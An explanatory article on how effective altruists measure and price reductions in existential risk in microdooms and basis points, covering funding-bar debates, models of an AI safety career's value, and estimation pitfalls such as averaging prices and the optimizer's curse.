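# Microdooms per dollar: how effective altruists price reductions in existential risk

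## What a microdoom and a basis point of risk measure

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and arithmetic to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. Many compare options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 10,000 people therefore counts as much as saving ten people for certain. Some members also accept longtermism, the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to future generations, who may vastly outnumber people alive today. Longtermists therefore give much of their attention to existential risk, the chance of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or through a permanent loss such as an unending dictatorship.

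A donor who wants to save lives now can start from an estimated cost per life saved. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (David Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Work on existential risk has no such natural unit of output. One group may study engineered pathogens and another nuclear war, and if either succeeds, nothing visible happens. To rank the two, a donor needs a common measure, and the obvious candidate is how much each lowers the probability of existential catastrophe.

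Effective altruists use two units for small amounts of existential risk. A basis point, a term from finance, is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. A microdoom is 1 in 1,000,000. A project that lowers the chance of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% removes one basis point, or 100 microdooms. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) supplies many of the risk figures in this debate, put the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million and the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand. By those estimates, eliminating the asteroid risk would remove about one microdoom, and eliminating the climate risk would remove about ten basis points.

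Prices convert in the same way, though some writers quote dollars per unit of risk and others quote risk per billion dollars:

| Dollars per basis point | Dollars per microdoom | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | 10 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1 |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 0.1 |

Linch Zhang's *.01% Fund* (2022) contains an early use of "microdoom". It proposed a fund for projects that could each remove at least a basis point of risk, and gave the figure 0.0001% beside the word without further explanation. In September 2023, Nikola Jurkovic's forum post about careers in AI safety explicitly defined a microdoom as a probability of 1 in 1,000,000.

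### The case for a common unit

Zhang wanted numbers because the longtermist grant proposals Zhang saw rarely explained clearly how the work would reduce existential risk, and never estimated how large the reduction would be if everything went well.

Jurkovic made a more theoretical case. Longtermists disagree about how much is at stake, and one may expect 10^20 future people while another expects 10^40. If each reports a project's value in future lives, their answers will differ by a factor of 10^20 even if they agree about what the project does. They can compare their estimates directly in microdooms, which measure only the reduction in the probability of catastrophe. A project's expected value is Δp × V, where Δp is that reduction and V is the value the catastrophe would destroy. When a donor divides one project's value by another's, V cancels.

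V cancels only when both projects do good by lowering existential risk. A donor choosing between a pandemic project and a malaria charity needs an estimate of V, or at least of the part of V that consists of people alive today. The two forecasters also have to mean the same thing by Δp, which is harder than it looks.

### A share of the risk, or percentage points

"A 0.01% reduction in existential risk" can mean a relative or an absolute reduction. In Thorstad's formulas, a relative reduction by a fraction f lowers a risk r to (1 − f)r, while an absolute reduction by f lowers it to r − f. Basis points and microdooms measure absolute reductions. Zhang confirmed, in reply to a reader's question, that the 0.01% in the fund's name meant 0.01 percentage points.

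A 0.01% reduction in risk can mean a drop of 0.01 percentage points, which is 100 microdooms, or a drop of 0.01% of the existing risk, which is less. If total existential risk this century is one in six, as Ord estimated, then 0.01% of it is about 17 microdooms, or a sixth of a basis point. If the project addresses a risk of one in a thousand, 0.01% of it is a tenth of a microdoom, and a funder who mistook this for 0.01 percentage points would overstate the project's effect a thousandfold.

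In practice people often estimate the relative reduction first and convert it to an absolute one. An example from the discussion of Zhang's fund takes a danger that dooms 3% of possible worlds and a project that removes about 5% of that danger, a reduction of 15 basis points. The result depends on how large one thinks the danger is. Somebody who put it at 0.3% would credit the same project, with the same 5% relative reduction, with 1.5 basis points. So two people who compare microdooms are partly comparing their estimates of the danger. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts based on his paper, calls the absolute form a bit nonstandard but treats the difference as minor, because it produces a figure 1/r times larger than the relative form would, where r is the existential risk. For anyone who puts that risk at 10% or above, this is a factor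 of ten or less.

### Dependence on other risks

A commenter on *.01% Fund* raised the subtler problem that how much a project reduces total risk depends on the other risks humanity faces. Suppose a project can eliminate a 1% risk of biological catastrophe that is independent of all other risks. If humanity faces no other existential risk, the project reduces the total from 1% to zero, or by 100 basis points. If humanity also faces a 99% risk from AI, it survives both dangers with probability 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%. Eliminating the biological risk raises that probability to 1%, so the total risk falls from 99.01% to 99%, a reduction of one basis point.

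Eliminating an independent 1% risk reduces the total probability of catastrophe by 100 × (1 − R) basis points, where R is the combined probability of catastrophe from all other risks. Whether a biosecurity project meets a threshold set in basis points therefore depends on the assessor's estimate of AI risk, even though the project does not affect that risk.

The commenter proposed measuring the proportional gain in the probability of survival. In the example, survival rises either from 99% to 100% or from 0.99% to 1%, and both are increases of about 1%. An optimist and a pessimist about AI would then give the biological project the same score. Zhang found the argument reasonable but had not formed a view. He had chosen absolute basis points partly for simplicity and partly to make comparison easier with funders such as Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025.

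The choice of measure doesn't affect how a single donor ranks existential-risk projects, because the donor divides every gain by the same baseline probability of survival. The proportional measure is useful when people with different views pool their estimates. The absolute measure is better when the donor compares these projects with causes outside existential risk, because there the pessimist should discount the biological project a hundredfold. If AI will almost certainly end the human future anyway, stopping a pandemic preserves very little of it.

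The distortion also grows with the level of risk. At Ord's estimate of one in six, or at the 19% that Thorstad reports as the median answer from attendees of a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, other dangers reduce a project's score by less than a fifth. Adam Elga, writing on the EA Forum, considered two independent risks. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one and a 99% chance of surviving the other, a small improvement in the 90% figure raises overall survival by 10% more than an equal improvement in the 99% figure. If the 90% were 80% instead, the advantage would be about 24%. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but not for the many people in this debate who think AI is more likely than not to cause a catastrophe.

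### Risk per century and risk over all time

A probability of catastrophe also needs a period. If each century carries the same risk r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

If r is 10%, the cumulative risk over three centuries is 27.1%. Over a very long future, it approaches 100% unless r is tiny, and Thorstad bases an objection on this.

Thorstad criticizes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2013 imagined humanity staying on Earth for another billion years at a population of one billion. That future would hold about 10^16 lives. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a hundredth of a microdoom, would be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad replies that this holds only if the cut applies to cumulative risk over the whole billion years. A cumulative cut of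 that size must leave humanity with at least a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving all ten million centuries. The formula then gives a risk per century, r, of about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, so Bostrom's seemingly tiny cut requires a risk per century some hundred thousand times lower than those estimates. Thorstad adds that cumulative risk is the wrong thing to measure, because people alive now may be able to lower the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but have little influence over what happens a million centuries from now.

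The arithmetic is right, but in a forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord pointed out that the project doesn't have to cause the long-run fall in risk. There only has to be some chance, say one in a million, that the fall happens for other reasons. Ord thought that plausible, since the nautilus family has lasted some 500 million years and must have faced annual risks of around one in a billion. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. A project could then add 1 in 100 million to the billion-year odds by raising the thousand-year odds by one basis point, from 1% to 1.01%, without controlling the distant future.

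How much a cut in one century's risk lowers the total risk therefore depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the risk is 10% in each of three centuries and roughly zero afterwards. A project lowers the first century's risk by one basis point, to 9.99%, and does nothing for the other two. The three-century total falls from 27.1000% to 27.0919%, or about 0.008 percentage points. The project removes 100 microdooms from the first century but only 81 from the total, because humanity has an 81% chance of surviving the next two centuries. A reader of Thorstad's blog series proposed a model with ten centuries at 10%, followed by a risk of one in a million per century. In that model, the same project would remove about 39 microdooms from the total for the ten dangerous centuries. If the 10% risk lasted a hundred centuries, the figure would be 0.003.

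Thorstad has accepted that the gap between the two measures shrinks if the risk falls within a few centuries. His critics do not need to be confident that it will. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10% chance that a state of near-zero risk is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity before it gets there. Together these divide the value of averting a catastrophe this century by about 100, a large reduction but far smaller than the one the constant-risk model implies.

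The same issue undercuts Jurkovic's hope that microdooms would let people set aside their views of the future. A reader objected that two forecasters may agree on how much a piece of AI safety work lowers risk over a given period, but one may credit it with a hundred times as many microdooms because they expect the dangerous period to be a hundred times shorter. This objection applies if a microdoom measures total risk over all time, but not if it measures risk up to a stated date.

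In November 2021 Zhang asked on the EA Forum how much money the movement should trade for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. When a reader asked what period this covered, Zhang said the next 100 years, to match Ord's book. Zhang's basis point is therefore a quantity of risk per century, which is the kind Thorstad recommends. Thorstad's argument then applies to the later step of valuing the basis point, where the donor has to decide how much future a survivor of this century can expect.

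### What counts as a doom

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* repeats the usual definition of existential risk, which covers threats of premature human extinction and of permanent, drastic damage to the potential for a good future. "Drastic" has no agreed threshold. Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers have no uniform account of which events qualify. Thorstad avoids the problem by modelling only extinction.

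Zhang first defined an existential catastrophe as any permanent loss that left humanity with less than 90% of the value of an optimal future. After some argument, Zhang settled on a catastrophe that permanently holds the value of Earth-originating intelligent life below 50% of what it could otherwise have been. This definition includes extinction, which leaves 0%, and a future of extreme suffering, which could go as low as −100%.

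Participants in the thread also saw problems with this. One thought it quite likely that, even without a disaster, the future will on average achieve less than half of what humanity is capable of, which makes it unclear what the disaster is being measured against. Another could imagine many long, happy futures, each far better than the present, that would still achieve less than 1% of the possible maximum. Under Zhang's threshold, these would count as existential catastrophes.

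A threshold also counts losses of different sizes as equal. Averting a one-in-a-million chance of extinction scores one microdoom, and so does averting the same chance of a future stuck at 40% of its potential, although the second saves only 60% as much value. The algebra behind Jurkovic's argument used the same V for both. One participant suggested pricing a simpler case, in which an asteroid that nobody else will notice in time has a 0.01% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone, independently of every other danger. A funder could decide what deflecting it is worth, then separately estimate how bad any other catastrophe would be compared with extinction.

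## How much to pay for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk

When Zhang asked in November 2021 how much effective altruists should pay to reduce existential risk by a basis point, he mainly had in mind organisations that decide which risks to study, such as the research group Rethink Priorities. A price per basis point caps the value of work on any single risk. At $100 million per basis point, eliminating Ord's one-in-a-million asteroid risk would be worth $1 million, and eliminating his one-in-a-thousand climate risk would be worth $1 billion. If every realistic asteroid project costs far more than $1 million, a longtermist organisation need not work on asteroids unless it has another reason to do so.

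For a funder with plenty of cash, Zhang would support paying about $100 million per basis point for a project if the estimate behind it was "resilient". He leaned towards paying $300 million for a similar but urgent grant. He leaned weakly against funding at $1 billion, though he thought research and seed money worthwhile, partly because richer donors might arrive later. He would refuse to fund a project at far above $10 billion.

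A reader asked whether the same rate held for tiny projects, such as $100,000 for a tenth of a microdoom. Zhang said it did, but he doubted that anyone could robustly estimate such a small effect. Finding and assessing a grant that small also takes a lot of time relative to the money involved.

He had reached $100 million by extrapolating from one project, which he declined to name. People had come to think it worth funding without much new evidence about it. He got the higher figures by allowing that he might be too optimistic about the project and that the movement might have more money in future. A friend got similar or slightly smaller numbers by dividing all the movement's funds by the remaining risk, then adjusting for the lower value of marginal projects.

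Other answers in the thread ran from $25 million to $100 trillion, largely because people were answering different questions. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who had taken part in the thread, later distinguished these questions in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026). A price per basis point can mean what the world is worth, what a donor would pay to do as much good as a global health charity, or how cheaply the best available projects remove risk.

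### What the world is worth

Sempere's own answer in 2021 was of the first kind. Suppose the population stays at N, a year of each person's life is worth $X, and each year counts for a fraction d less than the year before. The value of the future is then

N × X × (1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + …) = N × X / d

and a basis point is worth one ten-thousandth of that. With ten billion people, $10,000 a year and a discount rate of 3%, the price is $333 billion. Lower the discount rate to 0.01%, which Sempere thought closer to what a planner for the whole world should use, and it becomes $100 trillion, about a year of world output.

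The discount rate can reflect less concern for later people, or a yearly chance of some catastrophe that nobody can prevent. The price is inversely proportional to this rate, and thoughtful people disagree about the rate by a factor of hundreds. One reader also thought the model wasn't much help because its assumption of a constant population was too unrealistic. Sempere didn't really disagree, but thought the assumption understated the value of the future.

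The formula also treats a basis point as a fixed share of the future, but that share may depend on how high the risk already is. Removing one basis point of yearly risk doubles the expected future from 5,000 years to 10,000 if the risk starts at two basis points, but adds almost nothing if it starts at 50%. When Sempere instead modelled a one-off cut in the risk over a century, his range ran from $99 billion to $330 trillion.

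No effective altruist could pay these prices. One participant estimated the movement's funds at perhaps $50 billion, which would buy 15 microdooms at $333 billion per basis point.

### What would match a global health charity

A commenter called Khorton started from GiveWell's benchmark of about $5,000 per life saved. With seven billion people alive, lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 700,000 lives in expectation. At $5,000 each, that is worth $3.5 billion, even to someone with little concern for future generations.

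One reason replies gave for paying more is that killing eight billion people may be much more than twice as bad as killing four billion, because it ends the human future. A reason they gave for paying less is that some projects lower existential risk by helping civilisation recover after a disaster, and these save far fewer of the people now alive.

The best-known figure for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk is $20 billion, which people often mistake for a funding bar. It comes from a podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated $200 trillion per world saved, and 0.01% of that is $20 billion. Zhang could not reconcile this with what the organisation actually funded, which seemed to him far cheaper.

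Cotra's team was confident that global health could usefully absorb all of Open Philanthropy's money, and wanted to know whether longtermist work could too, which they were less sure of. They therefore made a conservative estimate of the effect of research to speed up responses to new pathogens, which could absorb a great deal of money. Cotra said that work on AI risk looked more cost-effective. The $20 billion figure is thus a floor on how much good longtermist money can do. If all the better projects run out, that sum can still buy about a basis point of risk reduction, but a funder who still has better projects available has no reason to pay that much.

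Even as a floor, $20 billion per basis point is justified only if the future is given some weight. Zhang calculated that it amounts to about $25,000 for each life saved among people alive today, roughly five times GiveWell's benchmark. Sempere also reads Cotra's number as a threshold for beating global development work, and says it doesn't show whether a funder could do much better within existential risk.

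### What the best available projects cost

Sempere argues that only the cost of the alternatives matters when choosing among existential-risk projects. As an analogy, he once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and mental health. He would pay that if he had to, but excellent headphones cost less than $500.

The same reasoning applies to any fixed budget. Suppose a funder has $1 billion and three projects to choose from:

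- Project A removes ten basis points for $300 million, or $30 million each.
- Project B removes seven for $700 million, or $100 million each.
- Project C removes one for $1 billion.

All three projects cost less than Khorton's $3.5 billion per basis point. A and B together use up the budget and remove 17 basis points, but a funder who accepted anything below $3.5 billion and happened to see C first would fund it and remove only one. The right bar here is $100 million per basis point, the price of the last project the funder can afford. This bar doesn't depend on the value of the world. A participant in the 2021 thread remarked that the movement would spend the same amount even if the whole galaxy were at stake. If the budget doubled, the funder could also afford C, which would raise the bar to $1 billion.

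Simon Skade's answer came closest to this method. He supposed that the movement had $50 billion and estimated how the risk of an existential catastrophe within a century would rise if it lost some of that money. He guessed 10% with all the money in place, 10.13% after losing $2 billion, and 17% after losing everything. The lost $2 billion would have reduced the risk by 13 basis points, so his price was $154 million per basis point. Over the whole $50 billion, his guesses imply an average of only $71 million, because the best projects get funded first. A funder who refused to pay more than this average would reject projects better than the marginal ones already funded.

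Zach Stein-Perlman started with $50 million, a sum he felt comfortable saying could buy a 0.01% reduction in existential risk (one basis point). He then considered the reverse trade and said he would absolutely not take $100 million away from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget, or from longtermist organisations, in exchange for one basis point. He settled on the sum he would feel uneasy trading in either direction, which was about $25 million of well-directed funding or $50 million of longtermist funding as people actually spend it. He suspected that others had named high prices because they, too, had asked only what would surely be enough.

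The reversal test is a good check on that bias, but the result depends on whose money one imagines taking. Another participant felt much better about drawing on Open Philanthropy's reserves than about cutting existing organisations. Cutting a good organisation removes some of the best work already under way, so imagining that cut suggests a lower price than considering the marginal dollar would. The reserves are the better comparison for setting a bar.

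Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to reduce existential risk, gave a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion, and probably more at the margin. He thought the movement was funding much better projects than that, but doubted they could expand drastically without losing their cost-effectiveness. His estimate and Stein-Perlman's differ by a factor of 20 or more, and the two disagree largely about how fast returns fall as spending grows.

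Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had guessed that the Long-Term Future Fund was 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. William Kiely assumed Todd was right, counted only present lives, and got $34 million to $340 million per basis point. Kiely acknowledged that this method was circular and called it wrong. It can't confirm Zhang's figure, because it starts from a guess about the cost-effectiveness it is meant to estimate.

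### An upper and a lower limit

Sempere wrote *Thresholds* for the charity evaluator SoGive some years before publishing it in July 2026. In it he tries to set upper and lower bounds on the price without assessing individual projects.

For the lower limit, he imagines that people trying to reduce existential risk spend all their money and eliminate the risk. They would surely think that worthwhile, so they should be willing to pay at least that price. He puts their funds at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%, or 700 to 3,000 basis points. Dividing the midpoint of the first range by the midpoint of the second gives about $5 million per basis point, and his simulation gives a mean of $5.4 million. He would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper.

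Sempere bases his upper limit on the largest effort he thinks humanity could mount: 10 to 100 million people, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year, for 5 to 50 years. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 32 million people, $63,000 and 16 years, for a total of roughly $32 trillion. If that effort lowered the risk from 100% to zero, each of the 10,000 basis points removed would cost about $3 billion. Sempere concedes that this limit does not strictly bind a small donor, who may care more about the future than civilisation as a whole does. He still treats a higher price as a strong warning, because a solution that expensive could not scale to the whole problem even if all of humanity backed it.

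The $3 billion figure is close to Khorton's $3.5 billion, but the two calculations share no inputs. Sempere's limits differ by a factor of more than 500, so they are useful only for judging extreme cases. He places a benchmark from AI safety research between them, with a median of about $27 million.

| Question | Answer from | Dollars per basis point | Dollars per microdoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the world worth? | Sempere in 2021, at a 3% discount rate | $333 billion | $3.3 billion |
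| What would match or beat global health? | Cotra (floor) | $20 billion | $200 million |
| | Khorton | $3.5 billion | $35 million |
| What do the best available projects cost? | Habryka | $1 billion | $10 million |
| | Zhang (fund, up to lean against) | $100 million to $1 billion | $1 million to $10 million |
| | Skade | $154 million | $1.5 million |
| | Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | $340,000 to $3.4 million |
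| | Stein-Perlman | $25 million to $50 million | $250,000 to $500,000 |
| What are the outer limits? | Sempere (upper) | $3 billion | $30 million |
| | Sempere (lower) | $5.4 million | $54,000 |

### From a guess to a funding rule

In 2022, Zhang proposed a fund based on his numbers. *.01% Fund* describes seed grants of $30,000 to $10 million for projects that could remove at least a basis point of existential risk at a total cost of $100 million to $1 billion, counting staff as well as cash. Projects that did well would then go to larger funders. The fund would mostly have avoided AI, because Zhang thought nobody understood the strategic situation there well enough for such numbers to mean much.

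Projects had to meet the target only in the case where everything went well, so it is looser than it sounds. A project that costs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of removing a basis point meets it easily, but in expectation it costs $1 billion per basis point. Zhang accepted that asking applicants for such numbers would produce some bad models, and that the fund might end up backing projects whose applicants together claimed to save ten Earths. He thought verbal arguments contained the same exaggeration, but that it was harder to see. By September 2022 he had no real plans to launch the fund, and he invited anyone with a suitable background to get in touch.

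Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, a quick study from the autumn of 2022, estimated that pilot schemes for growing food during a nuclear winter would remove a basis point of existential risk for about $260 million. That met the team's median bar of $500 million but not its stricter one of $100 million. The 70% interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, so the pilots might have passed or failed either bar by a wide margin. The researcher, who had spent 15 to 20 hours on the study, put more weight on the pilots' several plausible routes to impact and limited downsides. By the time the study appeared, effective altruism's funding had changed so much that the bar was probably out of date.

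Zhang was among the colleagues who commented on that study, and both of its bars lie within his range of $100 million to $1 billion. He warned about this kind of agreement in September 2022. He called his figures "relatively off-the-cuff" and said that if too many later writings and large decisions were built on them, the result would be information cascades, in which people copy an early guess and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. He had come to think the true price was probably higher. He also thought that overspending on marginal projects did more harm than underspending, so he favoured caution.

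Others had already begun reusing Zhang's figure. Sempere mentions an unpublished set of price estimates by Thomas Kwa that works backwards from it. Another forum post used Zhang's range to state that existential-risk work saves a present life for $125 to $1,250, which is $100 million to $1 billion divided by 800,000 lives. Joshua TM, a biosecurity grantmaker, objected that Zhang had proposed a price funders should be willing to pay without showing that any work could reduce risk at that price. He pointed out that a proposal for GiveWell to endorse charities that save a life for $500 would not show that any such charity exists.

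### New money in 2026

If the bar is the price of the last project funders can afford, it should rise as funding grows, and funding for AI safety has grown a lot. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) projects that the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy will go from $60 million to $350 million in a year, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million.

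More money may become available, since Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, about $37.8 billion at the company's valuation in February 2026. The pledges aren't legally binding, and some of the money will go to other causes. If all of it went to existential risk, Sempere's lower-limit calculation would give about $25 million per basis point instead of $5 million.

*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that both global health funders have lowered their cost-effectiveness thresholds, GiveWell from eight times its reference level to six and Coefficient from 2,000 times its own reference level to 1,000. The post attributes this largely to expected AI wealth, and cites Coefficient's remark that much of its anticipated funding depends on "some extremely volatile assets". The lower thresholds raise the price at which reducing existential risk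 is as cost-effective as global health. If $5,000 per life corresponds to GiveWell's old threshold, Khorton's $3.5 billion becomes about $4.7 billion under the new one.

The evidence that the bar for AI safety has moved is weaker. Coefficient Giving still expects to refuse many good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, one of its grantmakers, published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. When a commenter named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, he replied that some groups could spend more in net-positive ways but "not above our ROI bar on the current margin", while others were waiting for someone to assess them.

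That second reason means a funder's budget isn't its only limit. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and says that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. When staff time is the tighter limit, a funder should rank projects by the risk they remove per week of staff time as well as per dollar. A large grant at $150 million per basis point that takes a week to assess can then be better than one at $50 million per basis point that takes a six-month search for a founder.

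## Estimating how much risk a career or a grant removes

A funder who has settled on a bar still has to work out which projects clear it, and no experiment can show how much existential risk a project removed. If a grant lowers the chance of catastrophe this century from 10% to 9.99%, a catastrophe will still either happen or not, and either outcome is compatible with both figures. Sempere points out in *Thresholds* that a randomised trial would need several copies of the world. He is even more pessimistic about Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among people who achieve something together, because they would require many more copies.

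Estimates for AI safety usually start with a guess about what the whole field achieves, then divide that among the people working in it. Sempere prefers this approach because people have intuitions about an effect as large as a whole field's, but not about the very small chance that one particular researcher averts a catastrophe.

### Jurkovic's three models of a career

In September 2023, Jurkovic published three models of what one person's career in AI safety is worth and called them "extremely naive and simple". All three assume that AI poses an existential risk of more than 20%.

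The logarithmic model assumes diminishing returns. An ideal workforce of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and each doubling of the workforce contributes about the same amount. Jurkovic's result follows from the formula

risk removed by n people = 0.2 × ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + 100,000)

With 350 people in the field, one more reduces risk by 0.2 × ln(352/351) / ln(100,001), or 49 microdooms. The field has grown since. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) uses a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people, and at that size the formula gives 16 microdooms. The count covers only organisations known for AI safety, and including people who do such work elsewhere would lower the figure further.

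The Pareto model allows for large differences in how much risk people remove. It assumes that the 350 people then in the field were together removing ten percentage points of risk, and that a tenth of them accounted for 90% of the effect. In this model, the median person removes 31 microdooms and the mean is 286, which is higher than the 269 removed by someone at the 90th percentile.

The mean of 286 microdooms per person is ten percentage points of risk divided by 350 people. It is an average over everyone already in the field, so it doesn't measure how much risk a newcomer would remove. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people also remove about ten percentage points, or 290 microdooms each, but the next person removes only 49.

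The linear model assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would remove another ten percentage points of risk and that every newcomer would contribute equally, which comes to about 10 microdooms each.

| Model | Assumed reduction | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 350 people | 20 points at 100,000 people | 49 (next person) |
| Logarithmic, 1,100 people | 20 points at 100,000 people | 16 (next person) |
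| Pareto | 10 points from 350 people | 31 (median), 286 (mean) |
| Linear | 10 points from 9,650 more people | 10 (next person) |

If a career lasts 30 years and costs $100,000 a year, the logarithmic model implies a price of about $6 million per basis point with 350 people in the field and $19 million with 1,100. Both are far below the $100 million that Zhang would support paying.

Jurkovic concluded that one more professional removes at least one microdoom under every model. But the results are all proportional to an assumed total reduction of ten percentage points, for which Jurkovic offered no evidence. Sempere also had to guess, but thought the AI safety community's effect was "definitely" below five percentage points and used a range of 0.01 to 2. Replacing Jurkovic's ten points with that range lowers the Pareto model's mean from 286 microdooms to between 0.3 and 57.

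### AI safety research as a benchmark

Sempere wanted a price against which a funder could compare other projects. If a proposal removes less risk per dollar than ordinary technical research on AI safety, the funder might as well pay for the research. He calculated the price as

dollars per basis point = (people × yearly cost per person × years worked) / basis points removed

and used these ranges:

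- 300 to 10,000 people
- $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year
- 3 to 7 years of work so far
- 1 to 200 basis points removed by the whole community

Suppose 2,000 people have each worked for five years at $100,000 a year, at a total cost of $1 billion, and have together removed 40 basis points of existential risk. The price is then $25 million per basis point. Sempere's full range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the community might be smaller, careers shorter and the effect larger than he assumed, which would lower the price. It also suspected that people might cost more, which would raise it.

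This price is an average that includes past work, so it probably makes the next dollar look more effective than it is. Sempere replies that a funder can choose where the dollar goes. He points to MATS, a programme that pairs promising AI safety researchers with mentors, and argues that its selection and mentoring make it at least as cost-effective as the community's average. He also warns that the benchmark would need updating if a new billionaire funded all the plausible research.

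### Averaging the price or the risk removed

Sempere's simulation of this benchmark gave a median of $26.7 million per basis point and a mean of about $94 billion. The mean is about 75 times the top of his range and is unsuitable for funding decisions.

The average price per basis point can be very high because the risk removed is in the denominator. Suppose a $100 million grant is equally likely to reduce existential risk by 10 basis points or by 0.01. The price is $10 million per basis point in the good case and $10 billion in the bad one, so the average price is about $5 billion. But the grant removes about five basis points on average, and dividing its cost by that reduction gives about $20 million per basis point. If the bad case removed no risk, the average price would be infinite, but the expected reduction would hardly change.

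A funder with a fixed sum to spend wants to know how much risk it will remove on average, so the funder should average basis points per dollar. In Sempere's simulation that mean is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, so a funder who accepts expected value should treat AI safety research as costing about $7.4 million per basis point. The mean is better than the median because the research works very well in a few simulated worlds, which raises the average. The $94 billion figure reflects only the worlds where the research achieves almost nothing.

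### Pilot schemes for food in a nuclear winter

Marie Buhl, who wrote the quick study of emergency food production for Rethink Priorities, estimated the effect of one project. She started with an existential risk from nuclear war of about 0.18% this century, and checked it against Ord's figure of about 0.1%. She gave the pilots a 15% to 60% chance of getting governments or philanthropists to adopt strong food plans, and guessed that such plans would remove 5% to 30% of the existential risk from nuclear winter. She described both of these ranges as "just my intuition". She put the cost at $10 million to $100 million.

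The midpoints of these inputs give a much lower price than her $260 million per basis point. Multiplying 18 basis points by 37.5% and 17.5% gives a reduction of about 1.2 basis points, which at a total cost of $55 million is $47 million per basis point. The gap may come from the averaging problem, since she was also simulating dollars per basis point. The model's result changed each time she refreshed it and was sometimes negative. She discarded the negative results and took the median of 11 others.

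The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches emergency foods, had estimated that its work was roughly 100 times as cost-effective as Buhl's figure implies. Buhl attributed the difference mainly to the inputs. A commenter on Zhang's *.01% Fund* recalled that some funders had liked ALLFED less because its estimates seemed exaggerated. The commenter thought this was hard to avoid for people who are passionate about their work.

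### A calculator with a wrong input

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, published a career calculator in April 2026 to help decide whether to work on AI safety. It starts from the probability of an AI catastrophe, with a default of 0.75%, and assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far cuts that risk by 5% of its value, a figure taken from a forum comment. Hazem assumes that safety careers end when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, so a student graduating in 2029 would have 3.6 years of work before its expected arrival. Those years count as 1.7 years of average research, because junior researchers produce less, in a field total of about 15,000 years. Hazem also guesses that only 30% of the contribution is work that somebody else in the same job would not have done.

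These defaults imply that the career removes a few hundredths of a microdoom. Hazem had deliberately chosen cautious numbers, and attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%, and that even its most optimistic member had estimated more than 0.75%. Hazem could not say where the number came from, but had used the AI model Claude to find sources and had probably not checked this one. The post also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of AGI that doesn't exist. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

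Correcting the risk to 25% multiplies the result by 33, to roughly one microdoom. No one could have spotted the mistake from the original answer, because there is no measured value to check it against.

With the correction, Hazem and Jurkovic agree closely about the value of more research. Hazem's estimate is 5% of a 25% risk, or 1.25 percentage points, per doubling, and Jurkovic's logarithmic model gives 1.2. Their estimates for a career still differ by a factor of 10 or more, because Jurkovic counts a full member of the workforce while Hazem counts a few junior years, most of which someone else would have worked anyway. Hazem has some evidence that safety researchers are not fully replaceable. Applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. But that doesn't establish a figure of 30%, which Hazem describes as a judgment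 call.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if estimates are right on average, the highest ones are usually too high. A project can top a list because it is good or because its assessor overestimated it, and choosing the top project selects for both. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, give an example with three options that are all worth zero. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average.

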